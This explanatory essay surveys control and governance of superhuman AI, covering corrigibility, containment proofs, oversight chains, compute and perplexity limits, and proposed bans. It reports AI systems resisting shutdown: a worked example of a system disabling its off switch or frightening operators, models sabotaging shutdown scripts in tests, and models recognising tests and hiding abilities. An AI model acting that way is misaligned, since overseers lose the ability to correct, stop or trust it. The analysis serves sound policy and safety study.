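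Whether people lose whatever power AI systems gain is a separate question. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will acquire substantial power and asks whether this would disempower humans. He uses "power" to mean things that help many different agents achieve many different goals, such as money or control of useful technology. A new source of energy could give both people and AI systems more power. But if an AI system has the final say over who may switch off a data centre, people don't.

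Aguirre also tries to formalize the point with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. Roughly, a controller needs at least as many different responses as the thing it controls has ways of varying. A heater with only an on-off switch can't also keep a room at the right humidity. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to a fern in charge of General Motors. Even if the bylaws required the company to do what the fern wants, the fern couldn't give an order that fits any actual decision.

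But a controller only has to match the movements of a system that affect the outcomes it is meant to control. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking individual air molecules. A person could likewise control a very complicated system if she cared about only a few things she could measure and had a reliable way to act on them. People care about much more than that, including things they notice only after losing them, so the law is a real obstacle to general control of a superintelligence. It is a much smaller obstacle to controlling a system whose job is to keep a reactor below a certain temperature.

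### Directing people who know more

Institutions already direct people who are cleverer or better informed than their managers. Hospital administrators employ surgeons, and politicians appoint central bankers whose jobs they couldn't do themselves. If institutions can direct experts this way, they might also be able to direct AI systems.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, looks at why people can oversee experts who know more than they do. A legislature with a few economists on its staff can see whether inflation is near the target, question the central bank's governor, understand most of the answer and appoint somebody else next time. The bank knows more, but the gap is small enough for the legislature to form its own opinion. Rost calls this condition cognitive comparability and thinks theories of government have always implicitly relied on it.

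He draws six conditions for legitimate authority from political theory and AI safety research and applies them to an imaginary superhuman system with a limited public role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job and that people have a constitutional right to override or dissolve it.

| Condition | What it requires | Rost's finding for a superhuman authority |
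|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and a remedy needs new political theory |
| Accountability | It answers to a body that can judge its explanations and impose consequences | Weakens, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Human institutions can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, and partly a technical problem |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest what it does, even if it means well | Fails, and a remedy needs new political theory |
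| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government can't | Erodes, but better institutional design might help |
| Resilience | The rest of the system survives if it fails | Fails with a single system, but better design might help |

Subsidiarity erodes even if nobody breaks a rule. A legislature sees that the system handles treaties better than diplomats did and gives it fisheries as well, then water, then trade. Each decision is democratic and perhaps sensible. Emergencies add to the erosion, because a system that exceeds its mandate in a crisis and succeeds will probably get approval afterwards.

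Rost finds that several safeguards fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor and replace him. Suppose explanation, questioning and replacement each fail to catch one abuse in ten. If they fail independently, only one abuse in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three depend on overseers understanding the bank, and the overseers can't, the same one in ten may get past all three, and the three safeguards would then protect no better than one.

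One could object that the result follows from the choice of conditions, since anyone who requires citizens to understand their government's reasons will reject a government whose reasons nobody can understand. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results under his conditions, so the conditions are not designed to fail everything. But conditions that distinguish between human institutions may not be the right ones for something so unlike a human institution, and Rost accepts that failures may also reveal the limits of the theory.

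A citizen might instead judge the system by its record, as most people judge a surgeon. Rost takes this possibility seriously but thinks a superhuman system could foresee how people would measure its record and influence the measurements. He also distinguishes reasoning that people lack the instruments to read from reasoning that no human could follow even with perfect instruments. Better research could make the first kind readable. Nobody knows how much of a superhuman system's reasoning would be of the second kind, and much of his case depends on it.

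Human experts also check each other. A patient who distrusts one surgeon can ask another, equally skilled surgeon, who may be glad to find a mistake. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* quotes an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no adult on his side to advise him. Everyone he might ask for a second opinion is also a candidate for the job. A real child would have courts and trustees, who could protect him because they understand the business about as well as the candidates do.

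### What the impossibility proofs show

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that if people can't check a superhuman system themselves, no program could do it for them in every case. Their paper *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will ever stop running.

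The argument works by contradiction. Suppose a perfect checker could examine any program and determine whether it would ever harm people. For any harmless calculation, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and does something harmful if it stops. This program would cause harm exactly when the calculation stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether any such calculation stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can't be a perfect checker.

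For example, a program might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and cut off a city's electricity if it finds one. Mathematicians have not proved whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether this program would ever do harm.

A sensible operator would still refuse to run it. The theorem rules out a checker that always gives the right answer, but not one that blocks a program when it can't determine the answer. The Rust compiler works similarly. In the ordinary, "safe" part of the language, it rejects code that could use memory after releasing it, as Sumner notes, but it also rejects some code that would have run without trouble.

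The theorem is also about all possible programs, and it implies little about any particular one. A program that prints the word "hello" and stops is easy to prove harmless. The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, and it applies equally to spreadsheets, which people use safely enough. It also assumes unlimited memory and time, which real computers lack, though for a large program this makes no practical difference.

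Other proofs also set a very high standard. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* argues that complete control is unattainable, and defines it as predicting everything the system does and having it meet every safety requirement. People don't have that kind of control even over a dog. Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the stronger claim that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones. This would be decisive if it were proved, but it doesn't follow from the theorem about checkers. Aguirre writes more cautiously that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", partly because he still hopes that someone could build a very different kind of system with provable safety properties.

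An operator who blocked every system that nobody could prove harmless would have to block every large language model today. Researchers have no method for proving that a network of that size is harmless, and no definition of harm precise enough to use in a proof.

### Accepting correction

People would need much less certainty in advance if they could rely on the system to let them fix their mistakes. AI researchers call this corrigibility. Rost uses the definition from Soares and colleagues, in which a corrigible agent cooperates when people try to correct it, shut it down or change its goals, even though it has incentives to resist.

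An instruction to allow shutdown is hard to write down for a system that maximises a score. Suppose finishing its task is worth 10 to the system, shutdown is worth 5, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will press the off switch. The system can expect 9 (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) if it leaves the switch alone, but it gets 10 if it disables the switch.

If the developers made shutdown more attractive by setting its value at 12, the system would do best by getting itself switched off, perhaps by frightening the operators. If they set the value at exactly 10, the system would have no preference either way. It wouldn't fight the switch, but it would also have no reason to look after it. It would gain nothing by reporting a loose wire or by building an off switch into other programs it wrote. People want a system that helps to keep the switch working without wanting it pressed, and no single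 value for shutdown produces that.

A different approach is to make the system unsure of what people want. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI system that lets a person keep the off switch because the system and the person have matching interests and the person may occasionally know something the system doesn't. Suppose the system is considering an action that would be worth 10 if people like it and −8 if they don't, while doing nothing is worth 0. It can act at once, or ask a person who gives the right answer 90% of the time.

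| System's confidence that people would like the action | Value of acting at once | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8.2 | 8.02 |

The unsure system has a strong reason to ask the person first, but the confident one does slightly better by going ahead. In its case, the person is as likely to stop a good action by mistake as to prevent a bad one, and a good action gains more (10) than a bad one loses (8). This reason for deferring to overseers gets weaker as a system gets better than them at predicting what they want. People lose little if the system's confidence is justified, but if it is confident and has misunderstood them, they lose the off switch when they need it.

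Developers would also have to specify whose corrections a system should accept. A system that obeyed any user would also obey someone who had stolen it, while one that judged for itself whether orders were legitimate could reject a shutdown order as illegitimate. Even perfectly obedient systems would pose a separate danger if only a few people controlled them.

Rost sees three ways a superhuman system might accept correction, none of them satisfactory yet. It could value accepting constraints, but instilling that value is itself the alignment problem. Its design could make escape impossible regardless of its capability, but nobody has demonstrated such a design for a superhuman system. Or it could be too weak to escape, but then it isn't the kind of system he is asking about. He also leaves open the possibility that the system might conclude for itself that keeping people's trust is worthwhile.

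He compares this with the dictators of ancient Rome, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the office, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. He could perhaps have stayed on, but the people around him expected him to leave and could have made his life difficult if he hadn't. A superhuman system might not depend on anyone's opinion in that way.

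### Weaker systems that check stronger ones

People would not have to do all the checking themselves. Rost mentions research suggesting that weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger models. This might work because finding a mistake is often easier than avoiding one. The reviewers in the Bun translation were no stronger than the copies that wrote the code, but they still found bugs because they had a different job and hadn't seen the reasoning that led to the bugs.

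AI companies hope to extend this upwards by having each generation of systems help align and check the next. Aguirre answers with another story about the fern, in which it gets a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes instructions for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Every step seems to work, but in the end the company does what the fern wants only to the extent that its leaders already care about ferns.

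The story shows how small losses accumulate. If each step passes on the original wishes with 95% reliability, ten steps pass them on with about 60% (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). But the story gives the first child no way to see what the last adult is doing. If people can compare the results of each step with answers they already know, they can catch some errors before the next step builds on them. This works best in mathematics and programming, where good tests exist. It is least useful for questions such as what a society should want, because people have no known answers to compare against and the systems used for checking may share the mistaken assumptions of the system they check.

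### Power through access

A critic of *Control Inversion* can also argue that intelligence is not the same as power. The most powerful people are not the cleverest. They hold office and have money, armies and allies, which they mostly got from other people. A superhuman system on a computer with no network connection has none of these. It can affect the world only through the people who read its answers, and they decide how much more access to give it.

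This is a sound objection to the idea that power passes to a system as soon as it becomes clever enough. Aguirre replies that people will hand over the access themselves, under the same competitive pressure that turns tools into agents. He expects people will then be no more able to turn off these systems than they are now to turn off oil companies or the internet.

An off switch can work perfectly and still be useless if the people who control it can no longer manage without the system. A government could close its oil companies, for example, but it doesn't because its hospitals and food deliveries would stop. A hospital can turn off a faulty triage program right away if its nurses still practise ranking patients by hand. To preserve that option, the hospital has to keep paying for training that seems pointless while the program works, and that cost gets harder to defend as the program improves.

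## Bans, capability limits and treaties for superhuman systems

A hospital can drop a faulty triage program because its nurses can still rank patients by hand. If people permanently lost control of a superhuman system, they could not recall it or return to an older procedure. Some researchers, politicians and companies therefore want rules that apply before anyone builds such a system.

Liability would also come too late. The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. A firm worth a trillion dollars can't lose more than that, even if it does a hundred times as much damage.

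Recalls work only when people can repair early failures and learn from them. If each new generation of a system had a 2% chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the chance of at least one such failure in ten generations would be about 18% (1 − 0.98^10). A rule that applies before such a failure must rely on some other warning sign, and the proposals differ mainly in which sign they use.

### Limits on computation

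Aguirre wants governments to close what he calls the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He would start by limiting computation, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips and officials can measure how much computation those chips perform. His limits are 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running one. Hardware running at that maximum speed would take about 116 days to reach the training limit. Developers would have to report the computation they use, and security features in the chips, like those in modern phones, would help to enforce the limits.

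Below these limits, the duties would depend on whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it carries out complex, multi-step tasks without much human oversight, or if somebody could easily make it do so. A developer therefore couldn't avoid this classification by adding an approval step that the customer can switch off.

| System | Before training | Before release |
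|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three | No duties | No duties |
| Strong in one | No duties | Duties that depend on the risk and the use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk of major harm is below a set level) and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that also guarantees control and an off switch that nobody can remove |
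| Above either computing limit | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the limit |

Developers of systems that are strong in all three would also face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if they were careful. Developers of more limited systems would be legally protected from it. Strict liability could not compensate anyone for a permanent loss of control, but it might lead a company to build the weaker system instead, especially if insurers charged heavily to cover the stronger one.

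The main weakness of a fixed limit is that developers learn to do more with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, a system that takes 10^28 operations to train today would fit under Aguirre's limit in about two years. Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would restrict more ordinary software. The limit on running systems is also high. By Aguirre's own rough estimate of what a model needs to work at human speed, hardware at that limit of 10^20 operations per second could run 10,000 to 100,000 copies.

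The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, proposes a much lower limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), its technical governance team drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to register any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second, so an unregistered group just under that size would need about two years at full speed to reach the banned level.

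MIRI's draft treaty also addresses efficiency gains by banning research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a better training method may start as a few pages of notes, which are harder to find than a large data centre that inspectors can locate by its power supply. The team thought the treaty would be enough if countries adopted it at the time, but accepted that new methods could undermine it and that the political will to adopt it did not exist.

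### Banning superintelligence by definition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. As quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. The statement has no numerical trigger and doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or decide when scientists agree. That is reasonable for a petition, since people who disagree about methods can all sign it, but a criminal court would need a much more precise rule.

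The bill summarised in that document would set a more measurable limit by banning the construction of new AI data centres. Its definition includes sites that draw more than 20 megawatts at their peak and use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling, which an inspector could check quickly. But the same data centre can be used for protein research or for developing superintelligence, and the ban would leave existing data centres running.

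On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a forthcoming bill to ban superintelligence itself, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in a press release from Sanders's office titled *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

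The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also pause "advanced AI development", a wider category, until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that the state dissolves them.

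The first definition is much broader than what most researchers mean by superintelligence. It covers systems that only match people, so the bill would ban AGI too. It also leaves open which people to compare the system with. A prosecutor could argue that a leading chatbot already matches an average adult at writing, mathematics and law. The company's lawyers could reply that GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues. With prison terms at stake, judges would probably want Congress to clarify the definition.

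The sponsors have also given two accounts of how the bill would treat dangerous abilities. Sanders' office said in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* that the bill would outlaw systems with abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. According to the summary, the agency would only supervise the removal of such abilities. Some existing models have sabotaged a shutdown script in tests. Their makers might have to withdraw them under the first account, but would have to retrain them under the second.

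In September, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. By the end of November it was still a proposal. Democrats will take control of Congress in January after their gains in the November elections (Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, *Anthropic*, 2026). Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so unless this one passes before January, its sponsors will have to introduce it in the new Congress. A friendlier majority could give it a hearing, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

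### OpenAI's limit relative to people

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, on how intelligent AI should become relative to people. It argued, much as Aguirre does with the story of the slow chief executive, that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI wants the main condition for passing the first threshold to be that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

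OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests, as the basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and testers record the probability it gave to the one that actually came next. They then average the logarithms over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

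Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. With natural logarithms, its log-perplexity is about 1.04. Its perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit on intelligence would be a score that developers agree not to go below.

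The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the company's own scores a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) list the abilities he links to those scores.

| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's main test data | What OpenAI observed or expects |
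|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI can't yet name |

The last row shows the appeal of perplexity. A rule based on known dangers can't cover an ability that nobody has thought to test for, but developers could still agree to stop at 0.70. Perplexity also accounts for efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses, since a better training method produces a better score from the same number of operations.

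Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total log loss of 200. If the first divides the document into 250 tokens and the second into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. On OpenAI's scale, that is about the difference between GPT-3.5 and the models with transformative abilities. Testers could solve this particular problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

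The choice of test data is harder to fix. OpenAI's figures come from parts of its internal code that it kept out of training. Another company's model would probably do worse on that code simply because it wasn't trained on OpenAI's coding habits and in-house tools. If OpenAI shared the files, competitors could train on them, and the test would stop being useful. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of texts and test every model on it, but developers would first have to agree on its contents.

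Even a perfect comparison of perplexity would leave out much of what makes a model capable. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's own warning that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training, and a limit on perplexity would not have slowed it.

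A perplexity score doesn't measure how far a system exceeds people. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small models of the time beat people at predicting the next token. Those models could not run a company or do original research. The thresholds would therefore have to be based on the abilities developers have seen at each score. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

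Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not proposed a first limit, an organisation to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. It also has not shown how a developer would prove that people can monitor a model. Monitors now read the reasoning a model writes down, and Pachocki hopes for a successor to this method. A limit that depends on developing one could last a long time, or companies could lose patience and weaken the condition.

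### A speed limit on self-improvement

On the same day as OpenAI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would slow development without setting a ceiling. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already argued that developers must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), rejects a full stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable and sets out five principles for legislation.

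Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes rules proposed by Anthropic's CEO. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks when they begin to train a new model or use it internally, as well as when they release it. A government agency or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees. The authorities could stop a release, internal use or training if the risk to society was unacceptable, and could block a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities.

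The remaining principle is a waiting period. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Even if training took no time, at most about six generations a year could help build their successors with a 60-day wait, and about four with a 90-day wait. If each generation doubled the speed of research, research could become about 64 times faster in a year with the shorter wait and 16 times faster with the longer one. The wait would give people time to study each model, but it would not by itself stop developers from reaching superintelligence.

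Regulators would also have to decide what counts as improving the next generation. A model that fixes a company's payroll software frees an engineer to do research, and a model that writes a safety test may also reveal how to make its successor more capable. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait of its own, during which it can still use the new model for safety research. That would allow up to 26 generations a year, so the wait is more a test of the procedure than a serious limit on the pace of development. Anthropic has also moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January.

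An earlier Anthropic proposal, published in June, used a compute threshold to help determine which frontier developers would have to follow its rules (Anthropic, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial test protects universities and small firms, but it could also exempt a small, well-informed team that needs much less money. Anthropic suggests reviewing the criteria at least yearly and eventually replacing the compute threshold with capability tests.

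The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the five principles but doubts they would change much. The main developers already test their models, and a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without being honest. He also thinks companies have withheld some of the access they promised evaluators in order to protect trade secrets. His criticism applies most to rules that require only documents. A regulator that could stop a training run would have more leverage, provided it had the staff to understand the run.

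Casar responded to Amodei that laws are better than blog posts and that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei agrees that voluntary promises are not enough, but he differs from Casar in believing that developers can build such AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise, though thezvi notes that he doesn't explain how the company would find out that it couldn't build such AI safely.

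### Four triggers and four systems

To see how these triggers differ, consider a program that predicts protein structures, a current coding agent, a small model with the same abilities as that agent, and a superintelligence. Suppose the coding agent's underlying model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and has a log-perplexity of 0.76, and that its developer trained the small model on the larger one's answers, using 5 × 10^24 operations. The compute threshold is 10^25 operations, as in EU law and Anthropic's June proposal, and the perplexity limit is 0.70, a figure chosen only for this example.

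| System | The bill's definition | 10^25 training operations | Aguirre's three-part test | Perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model | Outside: too narrow | Outside: needs far less | Strong in one, so few duties | No comparable score |
| Current coding agent | Arguable | Caught | Probably strong in all three, so needs approval | Outside |
| Small model with the agent's abilities | Arguable, as for the agent | Missed | Same as the agent | Probably missed |
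| Superintelligence | Caught, if someone can show its abilities | Caught, unless training becomes much more efficient | Strong in all three, so needs approval, and banned above the computing limits | Caught, if better prediction made it so capable |

None of the triggers covers the protein model, which is right if the aim is to prevent loss of control. Someone could still misuse the model to help design a toxin, and that risk needs its own rules. The perplexity limit excludes the model only because it doesn't predict ordinary text. A dangerous system that doesn't predict ordinary text would also fall outside that limit.

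The compute threshold applies to the coding agent just as it would to a chatbot built on the same model. That mistake is tolerable if the threshold leads only to a safety test, but if it leads to a ban or a long pause, people lose a useful tool. Under the bill's definition, the agent's status depends on how a court reads "a broad range of domains or tasks". A system that is excellent at programming and uneven elsewhere might be legal until its maker improved its other skills, such as working with spreadsheets.

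The small model shows the weakness of measuring how a system was made. It can do everything the agent can, but its developer used a tenth of the computation. It may also have a worse perplexity score than the larger model, because it learned to do tasks well without learning to predict every kind of text equally well. Both ability-based triggers apply to it as they do to the agent, but to apply them, an inspector would have to know that the model exists and test it.

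All these proposals are meant to cover superintelligence, and the main difficulty is timing. An ability-based ban applies most clearly once a system has shown its abilities, but by then it may be too late to act. Developers could test a model at intervals during training and stop when its results came close to the limit. This would work if abilities grew gradually and the model did not hide them, but current models sometimes recognise tests, and Pachocki expects them to get better at it.

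Regulators could combine the triggers, using computation and perplexity to decide which training runs to examine and abilities to decide what to allow. Aguirre's tiers come close to this. A superintelligence trained cheaply and efficiently by an unmonitored developer would still avoid all four triggers, so these rules would have to work before training methods became that efficient.

### Treaties, talks and threats

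A national ban can't stop a developer abroad, and governments have agreed to very little so far. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence but warned that even one company abandoning its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

The dialogue that the United States and China announced in the same month includes a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could have helped if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had entered a Chinese government network instead, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds. In a narrower understanding, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear arms. That agreement covers one use of AI and would allow either country to develop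 a superintelligence for other purposes.

At the UN, too, leaders have asked for limits more often than they have set them. As the General Assembly opened in September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former heads of government and other public figures called for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. Constantin reports that a year later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. That July, over 1,300 employees of frontier companies had asked the US government to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowdown of automated AI research. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them.

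Without a treaty, states might restrain each other by threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making an aggressive bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project. It would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb data centres. Each state would hold back from such a bid because it expected its rivals to respond this way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already more or less in this position.

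The threat of sabotage deters racing only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose a government values getting superintelligence first at 100, slower, shared development at 20, and being successfully sabotaged at 0. Racing is then the better choice unless its rivals have at least an 80% chance of stopping it. They might have that chance against one enormous data centre, but they would have much less against a project that was spread over many sites or needed little computation.

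Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, because everyone can tell when a missile has exploded. A state watching a rival's data centre would have to guess whether the rival was training a superintelligence or an ordinary commercial model, and a mistaken attack could start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to explain in advance what would provoke an attack. This would help, but it would require much the same definitions as a treaty.

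### The case against restriction

The most common objection is that China will build whatever America bans. Trump has used this argument to call for lighter rules, and Amodei cites the fear that authoritarian states would build the technology first as one reason to reject a pause. His answer is to make Chinese development harder while American companies slow down. According to InfoCom, he wants to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, block remote access to data centres from China and protect model weights from theft. If this works, American companies can be more cautious. But these restrictions also give Chinese leaders less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together.

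The objection is strongest if whoever builds a superintelligence controls it. Aguirre thinks nobody would, in which case the country that wins the race would just be the first to lose control. The objection also applies much more to one country stopping alone than to a treaty that binds its rival too. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. Amodei's other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be safe, suggest he might still refuse.

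Those benefits could be very large. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if a superintelligence could prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a one-year delay that cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points would save more of the people now alive than it let die. Under that assumption, a delay that cut the risk by less would lead to more deaths among them. So a pause is easier to defend if its supporters can say what safety work they would finish in the meantime.

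This calculation probably overstates the harm from delay, because a ban on superintelligence need not stop narrower research. Protein-structure models already help biologists, and Aguirre expects tools to provide much of what people want from AGI. People would lose more of these benefits under the bill's broad definition or MIRI's low threshold, which would also stop or delay many controllable general systems.

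Critics also doubt that anyone could verify a limit. For now, training the most capable models takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide, and the chips come from a small number of factories. A limit on computation is therefore probably easier to verify than most arms-control promises about laboratories. But the small model in the example would already escape such a limit. Each gain in efficiency strengthens the critics' objection, so a government that waits for clearer evidence of danger may no longer be able to check compliance.

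## One set of rules or two

Lawmakers can limit AI too late, or they can limit it too early and take useful software away from people for no benefit. Which mistake worries them more depends largely on whether they think superhuman systems pose a different problem from tools. There are four main answers to that question.

| Answer | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Govern all AI as a tool | AI changes society slowly, and people can control it from outside the system | Ordinary law and stronger defences are enough |
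| Give superhuman systems a separate regime | Tool rules rely on repairing mistakes, and nobody could repair a permanent loss of control | Developers need permission before they build such systems |
| Put everything on one scale | Danger grows by degrees, and small harms can add up to a disaster | The same instruments serve for all AI and get stricter as the risk grows |
| Limit who commands the system | An obedient system serves whoever controls it, including someone who wants to seize power | Even well-controlled systems need rules for their owners |

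### All AI as a tool

The best-known case for treating all AI as a tool is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

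They expect AI to change society over decades, because a new ability has to pass through several stages before it affects many people. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. Training a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. A better model doesn't remove the delays at the later stages. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

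In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. This is weaker evidence of slow adoption than it looks, because use rose sharply when GPT-5 began switching to such a model automatically. A single product change removed much of the barrier, though changing how a hospital or a court works takes longer.

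Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They think people's power comes mostly from tools, which now include AI. An AI system's power depends on things outside it, such as permissions, money and people's cooperation. A program that made itself ten times smarter could design a better air traffic system, but airlines and governments would still have to install it. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, which they consider an incoherent concept as usually described.

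The 2025 paper "AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more here, because a system that could persuade almost anyone could get people to give it the permissions and money it lacked.

*AI as Normal Technology* proposes keeping control mainly through measures around the system, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege" (giving a system only the access its task requires). Against misuse, it recommends resilience, meaning many defences spread across society so that no single failure is a disaster. For example, if AI makes security holes easier to find, a government can pay people to find and fix them before attackers find them.

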